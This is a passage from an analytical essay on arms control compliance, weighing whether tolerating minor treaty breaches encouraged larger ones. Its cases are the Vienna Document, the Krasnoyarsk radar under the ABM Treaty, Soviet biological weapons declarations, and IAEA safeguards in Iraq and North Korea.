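Russia probably learned that it could stretch the exercise rules with little consequence. Other governments complained for years, but Russia kept using the same exemptions and declaring low troop numbers. This is a plausible precedent effect within this one agreement. Repeated exercises also gave Russian commanders practice in moving large forces quickly and made each new concentration of troops look more routine.

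There is little evidence that tolerating missing notices encouraged the 2022 invasion. Putin's stated reasons were NATO's expansion and his belief that Ukrainians and Russians were one people, which he set out at length in July 2021. Neither he nor his advisers are known to have cited the weak response to Zapad-2017 or to any other missing notice. If past reactions encouraged him, the reactions to the war in Georgia and the seizure of Crimea are far more likely to have done so. Those were grave breaches, so they cannot show that tolerating small breaches leads to large ones. The West also imposed sanctions and stationed troops in Poland and the Baltic states after the seizure of Crimea, so it did not simply tolerate that breach.

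Stricter enforcement of the exercise rules would probably have prevented little. Russia could have announced every battalion in February 2022 and still invaded. A penalty large enough to deter the war would have been far out of proportion to a missing notice, and governments were unsure what penalties they would accept even for the war.

### The Vienna Document after the invasion

In 2023 Russia stopped supplying the yearly data on its forces that the Vienna Document requires. That November it formally withdrew from the CFE Treaty, and NATO members suspended their own participation in response. The Vienna Document has no expiry date, and states can change it only by consensus. The 2011 version therefore formally remained in place in 2026, although Russia, which has the largest army in Europe, was ignoring much of it.

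Governments still follow some of the old customs when they find them useful. Before Zapad-2025, Belarus said it was cutting the number of troops taking part on its territory from about 13,000 to about 7,000 and moving the main manoeuvres away from its western border. It invited foreign observers, and American officers attended in September 2025, when Belarus was seeking better relations with Washington. Putin, visiting a training ground in Russia, put the total number taking part at 100,000.

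## The ABM Treaty and the Krasnoyarsk radar, 1972–1991

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements limiting weapons, one of them the ABM Treaty. They soon set up a commission to handle complaints in private, which it did for most of the 1970s. In 1983 the United States found a huge radar in Siberia that broke the treaty, and the Soviet government took six years to admit the violation.

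### What the 1972 agreements limited

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles. At first each side could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a group of missile silos, but in 1974 the two sides agreed to cut this to one. The treaty's supporters feared that if either side built a nationwide defence, the other would build enough missiles to overwhelm it. The Interim Agreement, the other half of SALT I, stopped both sides from starting new silos for intercontinental missiles. It also let the Soviet Union have up to 950 missile launchers on submarines if it dismantled an older launcher for each one above 740.

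Neither agreement allowed inspections. Each side relied on its own satellites and other sensors, and promised not to interfere with the other side's sensors or impede them through deliberate concealment.

A government that saw something suspicious could raise it in the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in Geneva at least twice a year from 1973. Neither side was supposed to publish the proceedings without the other's consent. According to testimony in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), American intelligence and policy officials reviewed each possible complaint, and the president decided whether to raise it. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, thought privacy made the exchanges more candid. He said Soviet officials would tolerate almost any language in a closed meeting, including talk of cheating, but reacted badly to the same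 charge in public.

### Disputes settled in private

In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw signs that the Soviet Union was using the radar of its SA-5 anti-aircraft system to track ballistic missiles. The ABM Treaty banned testing air-defence equipment in this way because such tests could have helped either side turn its anti-aircraft network into a missile defence. The United States raised the tests as one of four complaints at a special session in January 1975, according to a memorandum in the Ford Library. The Soviet side denied any violation and said that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars as test-range instruments. The activity stopped a short time later.

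Another of the four complaints concerned something the Soviet Union had never promised. During the SALT I talks it refused to accept an American definition of a "heavy" missile, so on the last day the United States announced its own in a unilateral statement. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was larger than the American definition allowed for a light missile. The two governments later agreed on a definition in the SALT II negotiations. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner until 1976, told the senators that the United States could not rely on unilateral statements to influence the Soviet Union.

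The clearest breach came in 1976. When a new missile submarine began sea trials, the Soviet Union had four months to finish dismantling the older launchers it replaced. Early that year, the Soviet Union fell behind on 41 launchers. Soviet officials admitted this before the Americans could raise it, and promised to finish by 1 June. They also accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin trials until then.

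The State Department later reported that the Soviet Union had met both conditions, but the columnist Jack Anderson, citing intelligence findings, wrote that the work had continued until October. The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* (1976), dated 29 October, described Soviet efforts as continuing, though by then new submarines had added more launchers to the list. Graybeal called the missed deadline the only clear Soviet violation he knew of, and said it broke the commission's procedures, not the limits in the agreement. A CIA official told the senators he had no evidence that the Soviet Union had ever exceeded its limit on working launchers.

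The Soviet Union also complained about the United States. From 1973, American crews working on Minuteman missile silos covered them with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. The United States said the shelters were only protection from the weather, but the Soviet Union objected that they hid the silos from its satellites. In 1977 the United States cut the shelters' size by almost half. The Soviet Union was still not satisfied, and in May 1979 the United States stopped using them. SALT II, signed the following month, banned any such shelter that impeded verification. Graybeal considered the complaint about the shelters the only legitimate Soviet one.

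American officials sometimes pursued breaches that they knew were harmless. The Soviet Union once reported dismantling several surplus test launchers according to the agreed procedures, when it had not fully followed them. The launchers were already out of use, but the United States complained anyway, to make clear that it expected accurate reports. Supporters of early enforcement recommend a similar approach.

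In written answers to the committee, Buchheim said that in every case either the Soviet practice had stopped or new information had removed the American concern. That record fits the managerial school's advice to keep asking questions. He and Graybeal had both led the American side of the commission, so they had some reason to defend it. Melvin Laird, a former defense secretary, had accused the Soviet Union of flagrant and repeated cheating, but Graybeal thought Laird had stretched the facts. Some public accusations were certainly wrong. American officials concluded that several large fires along broken gas pipelines, not Soviet lasers, had caused the supposed blinding of their satellites.

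But Graybeal said that the Soviet Union had "tested our will", and he warned that delays in raising complaints could encourage it to do so again.

### A radar facing the wrong way

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward (text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). A large radar deep inside the country could also help guide the interceptors that defend it. Such radars take years to build, so banning them inland would give each side plenty of warning if the other began preparing a nationwide defence. The treaty made an exception for radars that track objects in space.

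In mid-1983 American intelligence spotted a radar under construction north of Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. A 1985 press report, *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, put it more than 450 miles from the Mongolian border, the nearest one. It faced northeast, across Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space.

The January 1984 report in which the Reagan administration complained about Zapad-81 also covered the radar. According to *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*, the White House accused the Soviet Union of violating five provisions of various agreements and of "almost certainly" or "probably" violating four more. It put the radar in the "almost certainly" category and dropped the qualifier a year later.

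Many critics of Reagan's arms control policies agreed that the radar was a violation but disagreed with the administration about how much it mattered. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* described it as a possible "battle manager" that could direct interceptors over much of Soviet Asia. The CIA, however, judged the radar "potentially quite vulnerable" to attack, which would make it a poor basis for a wartime defence. The Federation of American Scientists argued in 1984 that the administration's charges would matter little strategically even if they were all true. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* (1985) pointed out that the site was ideal for closing the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage and not very useful for tracking satellites. If so, the Soviet government was lying about a radar whose real purpose was fairly unthreatening.

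### From denial to demolition

According to Everard's *Arms Control Discourse*, the Reagan administration made much less use of the commission during its first term, while public accusations of cheating multiplied. The Soviets responded much as Buchheim might have predicted. This is weak evidence that private complaints work better, because demolishing an enormous building is a much bigger concession than ending a series of radar tests.

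Soviet officials kept defending the radar in public after admitting among themselves that it conflicted with the treaty. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, an arms control official on the Communist Party's central staff, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty, according to a translation published by George Washington University. Another internal paper, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, responded to the American charge by pointing to a new American radar at Thule in Greenland. Soviet officials made a similar complaint about Fylingdales in England. Neither site was on American territory, but the United States replied that it was only modernizing radars that predated the treaty.

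In September 1987 the Soviet government let American congressmen tour the unfinished radar site, and in October it halted construction. The radar was still standing two months later, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty.

The next summer, Reagan's advisers disagreed about whether to declare a "material breach", which would have given the United States legal grounds to suspend or end the ABM Treaty. His national security adviser, Colin Powell, described the disagreement in a July 1988 *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. Later that month, a Soviet official offered to dismantle the radar while still denying that it was a violation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313* contains Reagan's instructions for that August's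 review of the treaty, which were to get Soviet agreement to dismantle the radar. The review did not settle the matter, and the United States then declared that it could not conclude the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which would cut long-range nuclear weapons, while the radar stood. Reagan left office without declaring a material breach.

In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told US Secretary of State James Baker that the radar would come down. He also admitted that it was for early warning and that the Soviet Union had chosen the site for convenience and to save money, according to Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019). A month later he told the Soviet parliament that the station was "an open violation" of the treaty, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The Soviet Union dismantled the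 radar without ever putting it into service.

### Did American leniency invite the radar?

Some critics blamed the violation on American leniency in the 1970s. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* accused American officials of refusing to acknowledge Soviet violations, and raised Iklé's question of what to do after detecting them. The timing is at least consistent with this view. Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) dates the Soviet government's approval of the radar to September 1979, after six years of quiet diplomacy in Geneva. That month, Graybeal told senators he knew of no Soviet violation of the SALT I agreements themselves.

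But the Heritage Foundation also argued that the Soviet Union decided shortly after signing the ABM Treaty to subvert it. If that is true, later American leniency cannot explain the decision. The radar would instead support the screening claim, that the Soviet Union was unreliable from the start.

The critics' premise that the United States had simply let breaches pass is also doubtful. By 1979 it had imposed few penalties, but it had raised a long list of suspicions, including some trivial ones, and the activities it complained about had mostly stopped or turned out to be legal.

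The speculation about American silence over earlier radars, which Chayes and Chayes mention, is more plausible. In 1975 the Soviet Union began building an early-warning radar of the same family at Pechora, a few hundred kilometres from the Arctic coast. If Soviet officials concluded that the United States would interpret "periphery" loosely, a site further inland may have seemed less risky. But Podvig writes that the Soviet Union hoped to avoid a conflict with the treaty by classifying the Krasnoyarsk radar as a space-tracking one. Officials who expected the United States to ignore an obvious violation would have had less need to disguise it.

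The best evidence about Soviet motives comes from a 1995 book, quoted by Krepon, by Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, two Soviet experts who took part in arms control negotiations. Soviet officials debated the site at length. Building at a legal location in the far north, such as Norilsk, would have meant working in brutal weather without infrastructure. The defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff were decisive in the choice of Krasnoyarsk, and "the economic rationale proved the determining factor".

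The former officials' account is good evidence that cost was the main reason for breaking the rule, although they may prefer to remember saving money rather than preparing for nuclear war. Their account fits the radar's design and direction, and Katayev's note, which he did not write for the public, also describes the radar as covering the northeast.

The cost explanation does not entirely rule out the impunity claim, however. Savel'yev and Detinov add that nobody could have imagined such serious political complications. A government is more likely to break a rule to save money if it expects no serious consequences. Soviet officials may have expected none because earlier disputes had ended mildly, because they trusted their cover story, or because the generals who favoured the site gave little thought to diplomacy. No Soviet official is known to have cited the mild American response to earlier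 disputes as a reason for choosing Krasnoyarsk.

### Why the violation did not prevent START

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START on 31 July 1991. It required much deeper cuts than SALT I, and the United States and Russia completed them by the December 2001 deadline. A serious violation of one agreement therefore did not ruin the next, more demanding one, which counts against the screening claim.

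The Krasnoyarsk case is weaker evidence against the impunity claim, because the United States did not tolerate the radar. It protested for six years and refused to conclude START until the Soviet Union gave way. People who favour firm enforcement can reasonably count this as a success, though it came late and followed a halt in construction that the Soviet government had presented as a goodwill gesture.

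The threat worked partly because Gorbachev, in Krepon's words, "wanted and needed" a treaty. An earlier leadership had decided on the radar, and Ustinov had died in 1984. The Soviet Union also lost little militarily by giving it up. Podvig notes that the only American missiles able to exploit the gap in coverage were on submarines in the Pacific, and that these were very unlikely to be used for a disarming first strike. The reversal is therefore poor evidence about whether a state would give up something it considered vital.

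The radar was a smaller obstacle to START than missile defence, which Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, recalls as the main hurdle when he took over the Soviet delegation in 1989. The Soviet Union had insisted that the United States promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for a fixed period. Shevardnadze dropped this demand at the same September 1989 meeting where he gave up the radar, so it is hard to tell how much either concession helped. Even after both concessions, the negotiators needed almost two more years to finish START.

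START provided for on-site inspections and detailed exchanges of data, neither of which SALT I had, so the United States did not have to trust the Soviet Union's word. Before the signing, the Soviet side declared that it could withdraw from START if the United States violated or abandoned the ABM Treaty. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, as the treaty allowed, but Russia stayed in START.

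## The Biological Weapons Convention and its yearly declarations

In April 1972, a month before it signed the ABM Treaty, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing, producing or keeping biological weapons. The Krasnoyarsk radar was too big to hide from satellites, but a weapons laboratory can look much like any other laboratory. The Soviet Union secretly ran dozens of biological weapons sites until it collapsed. In its last years, it also submitted the yearly reports on its biological facilities that the convention's members had agreed to provide.

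### A ban without inspectors

Britain's original draft included inspections and a ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). A state that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The convention's members created a UN support unit in 2006 and agreed in 2022 to enlarge it from three staff to four, but the convention has no international organization to carry it out, as the chemical weapons ban does.

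The convention was a shallow commitment for the United States, which had announced the end of its own program in 1969. It would have been a very deep one for the Soviet Union, which had started its program in 1928, but without inspectors the Soviet government could sign and continue the program. At the end of 1971, months before signing, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion. By Leitenberg's count, the program eventually included 40–50 research, development and production facilities, spread across three ministries and a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat.

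The FBI and the US Army may have given Moscow an excuse. After 1969 they used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that the United States was secretly continuing its program. Other American officials found out in 1971 and stopped the operation by the middle of that year. If Soviet leaders believed the story, they may have been copying a violation that never happened. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception had not influenced the Soviet decision, though the surviving party documents he used start only in 1986.

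### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979 an outbreak of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed 64 people, according to the doctors in charge. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military biological facility, which the National Security Archive places just upwind of the affected neighbourhood. The United States asked about the outbreak regularly from March 1980 and kept getting much the same answer. It was still asking nine years later, when a U.S. State Department (1989) cable said that Washington "would appreciate further clarification" about the site.

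The response was mild partly because the evidence was poor. Most of it came second-hand from Soviet doctors, according to another National Security Archive account, and an American professor living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. Some scientists also pointed out that a leak could have come from defensive research, which the convention allows.

The United States had also damaged its own credibility. It accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for attacks in Southeast Asia, where witnesses described a "yellow rain". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, wrote for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 1991) that the yellow samples were full of pollen and that none had proved to be anything but bee droppings. The American government still repeated the charge. Meselson had also doubted the American account of Sverdlovsk, but after the Soviet collapse he led a team that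 investigated there. In 1994 the team reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

The United States never complained to the Security Council about Sverdlovsk. Russia used the complaint procedure in 2022, over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, but failed to achieve its aims, according to The Trench's *The BTWC Confronting False Allegations And Disinformation* (2023).

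### What members agreed to report

In September 1986, the convention's members agreed on confidence-building measures. Each state would report every year on its high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, and its efforts to publish research and connect scientists. The first reports were due by 15 October 1987 and later ones by 15 April each year, covering the previous calendar year. In 1991 the members expanded the reports to cover national laws, vaccine factories, biological defence programs, and past offensive and defensive programs. They also added a form on which a state could declare that it had nothing to report.

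These commitments are low-stakes because a report takes a few weeks of office work and missing one has no penalty. For almost twenty years, UN officials did not have the authority to send reminders. They bound the reports, untranslated, into a document that typically ran to more than 1,000 pages. The support unit still has no mandate to analyse the reports.

The table shows how many states reported in selected years. The figures up to 2021 come from the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), those for 2023 and 2024 from CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), and the last figure from the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025).

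| Year | States that reported |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 17 |
| 1991 | 43 |
| 1996 | 52 |
| 2003 | 35 |
| 2011 | 69 |
| 2016 | 83 |
| 2021 | 92 |
| 2023 | 106 |
| 2024 | 113 |
| 2025 | 108 by 12 September |

Only in 2021 did half of the members report for the first time. The convention had 189 members in 2025.

### Why reports go missing

Some states that missed declarations were very unlikely to be violating the convention. Denmark filed nothing from 1998 to 2004, and Sweden skipped 2002 and 2003. As of 2021, Barbados, Nauru and the Holy See had never filed.

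Daniel Feakes, who heads the support unit, described the usual obstacles to reporting at a meeting recorded by the United Nations (2025): many officials responsible for the report know little about the subject, have other priorities, or lack the legal authority to demand information from other parts of their government. About 60 such officials responded to a survey the unit ran at a workshop in 2024. Almost half said they needed guidance or significant help, and 42% had done the job for two years or less.

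The effect of training also suggests that lack of capacity is a large part of the problem. The unit has run 55 training activities since 2022, and the number of members that have never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. If most of those states had been hiding something, training in how to fill out the forms would have made little difference. But governments that ask for training are probably the more willing ones. In 2022 the unit said it had received little information from the others about their reasons for not filing, so some may not care. *A Modular-Incremental Approach to Improving Compliance Verification With the Biological Weapons Convention* also treats bad intent as a possible reason.

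Even governments that file reports seem to have little interest in those from other countries. Only 7% of the officials in the survey regularly read them, and 29% never did. *BWC confidence building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues) attributes the reports' limited usefulness partly to this lack of analysis, along with low participation, doubts about accuracy and restricted access. In 2025 about 65% of the reports were open only to other members.

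### What a perfect record concealed

Nine states filed declarations every year from 1987 to 2021: Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, whose place Russia took in 1992. For the first five of those years, the Soviet Union was running the largest known biological weapons program in history.

The Soviet reports contained some true information. According to a U.S. State Department cable, the first listed two military research institutes. The Soviet Union also declared the military site at Sverdlovsk, which it described as an epidemiology centre. In February 1991 President George H. W. Bush told Congress that the United States welcomed the reports but believed that illegal work was continuing at several facilities, some of which the Soviet Union had not declared.

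For most states, an honest report takes little more than the time needed to write it. An honest Soviet report would have admitted a huge violation, while a false one took no more effort than any other state's report. Since nobody checked the contents, honest and dishonest states could both file, which is another instance of the pooling problem.

States that file their declarations may even be more likely to be cheating than states that don't. Suppose that one state in a hundred has a secret weapons program, that all such states file to avoid suspicion, and that half of the others file, roughly as in 2021. The probability that a state is cheating would then be about 2% if it filed, up from 1% before we knew, and zero if it didn't. These assumptions are extreme, and one known case can't show how violators usually behave. But a state with a large secret program has a good reason to file, and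 it probably has officials who know the subject well.

Foreign governments learned far more about the program from people than from the reports. In October 1989 the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain and described the program to British and American officials. The two governments protested in March 1990, and over the next 16 months their leaders and diplomats pressed Gorbachev and Shevardnadze as many as 15 times to shut it down. Party documents show that Gorbachev knew about the program, but he repeatedly denied that it existed. Soviet leaders had been discussing the program since at least November 1986, two months after agreeing to the yearly reports, when the proposal was to destroy the stockpiles and keep everything else.

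Russia admitted breaking the ban in 1992, after Boris Yeltsin took over and the United States pressed him. According to The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban*, deputy foreign minister Grigory Berdennikov said banned activities had continued from 1946 until March 1992, when Yeltsin ended them by decree. Even by the official account, the program outlasted the Soviet Union by about three months.

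### Two attempts at verification

More defectors said the work had not stopped in March. In September 1992 the United States and Britain got Russia to sign a trilateral statement promising access to its military biological sites. Leitenberg writes that Russian negotiators then "ran these negotiations into the ground" between 1993 and 1996, and that three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Russia denies having any illegal program, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

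Western governments did much better with the civilian sites. American and European programs paid to convert facilities that had belonged to Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry, which gave outsiders enough access to confirm that the facilities were doing legitimate work. This is what the managerial school would expect, since it holds that help achieves more than accusations, but the difference could also be explained by the civilian institutes' desperate need for money and the defence ministry having more to hide.

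The other attempt covered all members. In 1994 they set up a group to draft proposals for a legally binding agreement, including "possible verification measures", according to the mandate reproduced by The Trench (2014). The group produced a long draft protocol that included declarations and visits to facilities. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing among other things that it would give a false impression that an international body could verify the ban, according to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*. American officials also feared that visits would expose commercial secrets and their own defensive research. Developing countries complained that the export controls discriminated against them.

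The group worked by consensus, so one major objection was enough to stop it. Several delegates wanted to continue, according to CBW Events (2025). The members' next review conference ended without a final declaration.

Since 2023 a new working group has been discussing verification again, under the same consensus rule. In December 2025 members could not agree on rules of procedure for their annual meeting, which ended on the first of its three scheduled days (BWC Meeting of States Parties, *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties*, 2025). Of the dozen or so delegations that spoke, none explicitly supported Russia's position (CBW Events, 2025). By August 2026 delegates had highlighted 90.6% of the working group's draft report in green (CBW Events, 2026), but the chair had set aside disputes over sanctions and the consensus rule. The group's last scheduled session of 2026 opens on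 7 December.

### Did tolerance weaken the convention?

The record of missing reports is mostly evidence against the idea that members weakened the convention by accepting missing and false ones. If tolerating missing reports led to more of them, participation should have declined. It did fall between 1996 and 2003, but by 2024 it had more than tripled, only partly because more states had joined. States that didn't file still went unpunished, but they now got reminders, training and easier ways to file.

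False reports did more harm, but they can't have caused the Soviet program, because the leadership had expanded it 15 years before anyone agreed to exchange reports. The expansion also came before the convention existed, so the Soviet Union was unreliable on this subject from the start, and tolerance of earlier breaches can't explain the expansion.

Gorbachev's government was more reliable on some subjects than on others. It concealed the biological program while keeping the Stockholm rules on military exercises and agreeing to demolish the Krasnoyarsk radar. This is a problem for the screening claim, because observers who judged the government by any one of these agreements would have been badly wrong about another.

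The failure of the protocol also fits poorly with the idea that impunity ruined the convention. The United States, which had complained the most about Soviet cheating, ended the talks. Soviet deception may have strengthened its belief that inspectors would miss a determined cheater, but the same history was also an argument for inspections. The Bush administration was also sceptical of arms control in general, and in December 2001 it gave notice that it was leaving the ABM Treaty.

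Tolerance may have mattered more inside Russia. Yeltsin promised to dismiss the military officials who had run the program and had advised him to continue it, but he left them in their posts. Their ministry then kept foreigners out of its laboratories. This fits the impunity claim, though these officials had resisted outside scrutiny for decades and might have kept resisting under any threat short of dismissal.

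The United States had made START depend on removing the radar, but it signed the treaty in July 1991 without requiring an end to the biological program. It had known about the program in detail for more than a year. Setting the same condition might have forced Gorbachev to act, but he was much weaker by then, and satellites could confirm that a radar was gone but not that dozens of laboratories had changed their work. The demand could also have prevented the deepest cuts in nuclear weapons the two countries had ever agreed to.

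## Nuclear safeguards in Iraq and North Korea

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, has an international organization whose inspectors check on its members. Iraq passed their inspections for years while it was secretly trying to build a bomb. North Korea took more than six years to let them in, was soon caught making a false declaration, and tested a bomb in 2006.

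### What members had to accept

States that join the treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Within 18 months of joining, each must bring into force a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state must declare all its nuclear material, and inspectors check that none is missing. Before 1991, governments in effect asked the agency to monitor only the plants and material they had declared, according to *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

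The agency could also ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had never done so before the 1991 Gulf War. If a state refused, the agency could only report the refusal to the UN Security Council.

As with the yearly reports under the Biological Weapons Convention, honesty was cheap only for states with nothing to hide.

### Iraq passes its inspections

Iraq's secret nuclear program apparently began in 1981, according to David Fischer's history of the IAEA, which the agency published in 1997. Much of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad that inspectors already visited. Before the Gulf War, inspectors had gone to only two or three facilities there, under heavy escort, according to Demetrius Perricos, who took part in the first inspection after the war and was interviewed for *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series by the American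 national laboratory PNNL. Earth banks 30–40 metres high, built to protect the site from air attack, hid the rest. Iraq was experimenting behind them with two methods of enriching uranium and with plutonium production, according to Physics Today (1992).

Inspectors came only twice a year because the agency set the frequency of inspections by the amount of nuclear material at each plant. It assumed that a country would need 25 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8 kg of plutonium for its first bomb. Iraq had more than 25 kg of highly enriched uranium at Tuwaitha, but split it between two reactors that each held less than that. Fischer suggests that counting the site's total would have meant at least four inspections a year.

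On 27 November 1990, almost four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the IAEA announced that it could account for all the safeguarded material in Iraq (Hansard (1990)). This was true but not very reassuring, because the secret program had not used any of the declared material.

Iraqi officials later admitted that they had planned to divert all their highly enriched uranium after the November 1990 inspection and turn it into metal for a bomb by April 1991, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. At two inspections a year, the next one would have come around May, after that deadline. The outside world learned of the plan only in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had supervised Iraq's weapons programs, defected to Jordan.

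After the war, the Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers in Iraq. During the second inspection, Iraqis removed equipment against the chief inspector's orders, and photographs linked the equipment to undeclared enrichment, according to a 1991 IAEA report. In July 1991, the agency's Board of Governors found Iraq in violation of its safeguards agreement, the first such finding since safeguards began in 1959. The program had employed thousands of people. Rolf Ekeus, who ran the UN commission disarming Iraq, estimated that Iraq could have produced enough material for a bomb within 12–18 months, but a group of nuclear weapon designers thought it was at least three years from a crude weapon.

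An observer could learn almost nothing from Iraq's clean record, because Iraq could pass these inspections about as easily while cheating as while complying. In the same way, the unreliable parties in the earlier made-up example nearly always keep an easy pledge. Throughout the years when it looked compliant, Iraq was in fact breaking its early promise to declare all its nuclear material.

Better clues were available. Roger Richter, a former inspector, warned in *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector* (1981) that prior notice of inspections and inspectors' limited authority gave Iraq many chances to divert material. Jacques Baute wrote in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that by the late 1980s the agency could also have pieced together Iraq's intentions from quite a few public sources. Fischer adds that Western governments tended to favour Iraq in its war with Iran, which may have helped Iraq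 escape detection.

### North Korea's late agreement

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union had made this a condition for supplying nuclear power reactors, which never arrived.

North Korea's safeguards agreement was due by June 1987. The IAEA sent the wrong form, and nobody noticed until the North Koreans rejected it as a violation of their sovereignty. By then the 18-month deadline had passed. Brookings' *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite* (2004), a chapter by three former American officials who had worked on North Korea, calls the general attitude "mystifyingly lackadaisical". The agency then allowed another 18 months "without objection", according to History News Network's *The History of the 1994 Agreed Framework* (2006). North Korea missed that deadline too. The United States urged the agency to act, but it did little.

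By February 1990 North Korea was setting conditions. It wanted American nuclear weapons out of South Korea, an end to the huge annual American and South Korean military exercise called Team Spirit, and the right to cancel the agreement if it disliked the attitude of the nuclear powers, according to a fact sheet from the research group SSPC.

North Korea soon got much of the first two. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons worldwide, a step aimed mainly at the Soviet Union, and South Korea's president later declared the country free of nuclear weapons. The United States and South Korea cancelled Team Spirit for 1992, and a senior American official met a North Korean counterpart in New York. North Korea signed its safeguards agreement in January 1992 and brought it into force on 10 April. Between those dates, American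 officials worried that it was stalling again and discussed what "nooses" they could tighten, according to the National Security Archive (2017).

In 1991, Reginald Bartholomew of the State Department objected to paying North Korea to honour the NPT. He argued that once the United States began paying states to meet obligations they had freely accepted, there would be no end to the payments.

The first missed deadline was poor evidence about North Korea, since the agency had caused much of the delay. Many other members were also years late, most of them small countries with no nuclear industry. The second missed deadline was more informative because North Korea had something to hide. It was running a reactor well suited to making plutonium, and around 1987 it had begun building a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium from used fuel. But anyone who knew this had much better evidence than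 the late paperwork. The reprocessing building was about as long as two football fields and stood near the reactor, though some American analysts suggested that it made synthetic fibre.

Tolerating the delay in paperwork also did direct harm, because other countries lost their best chance to see what North Korea was doing. North Korea later said it had first separated plutonium in 1990. If the agreement had been in force by then, inspectors could have been monitoring the reactor and the fuel.

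Foreign neglect gave North Korea time, but it is much less clear that this tolerance encouraged the program itself. North Korea had started building the reactor in 1979 and began the reprocessing plant before it missed the second deadline, so it apparently already intended to pursue the program.

### The plutonium that did not match

In May 1992 North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation. Inspectors visited the reprocessing plant and wiped surfaces to collect traces of material. After its failure in Iraq, the agency had gained access to much more sensitive analysis. Perricos says in another PNNL interview that the North Koreans "didn't know what we could learn".

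The samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, and that the waste it had handed over did not come from separating the plutonium it had shown. The International Atomic Energy Agency could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

Waste stored at two undeclared sites might have resolved the question. American satellite photographs showed that North Korea had buried one of the sites and planted trees and shrubs on top. North Korea refused to let inspectors in, saying the sites were military. Blix then demanded a special inspection, and in February 1993 the Board of Governors backed him and gave the country a month to comply.

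On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. In May the Security Council voted 13–0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, merely to "invite" North Korea to honour its safeguards agreement, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997). After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

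A year later North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed most of the evidence of how much plutonium it had made. The United States proposed sanctions, and North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994 and came back with a North Korean offer to freeze the program.

North Korea's noncompliance appeared to escalate from late paperwork to a false declaration, a refused inspection and destroyed evidence, but the later steps may have been parts of one cover-up. North Korea had separated the plutonium before its safeguards agreement came into force, and each new breach helped to hide how much. Other governments responded to the breaches with condemnation and threats, though the Security Council never agreed on sanctions.

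Some critics thought the pressure made things worse. The Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* blamed a "crime-and-punishment" strategy. In October 1992, partly out of frustration with North Korea, the United States and South Korea agreed to prepare for another Team Spirit military exercise in 1993. Donald Gregg, the American ambassador in Seoul, called this one of the biggest mistakes of US policy towards Korea. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT during the exercise.

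### What the Agreed Framework froze

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea froze its working reactor, two larger reactors under construction, its reprocessing plant and its fuel factory, and promised to dismantle them eventually. Inspectors stayed at the site to monitor the freeze.

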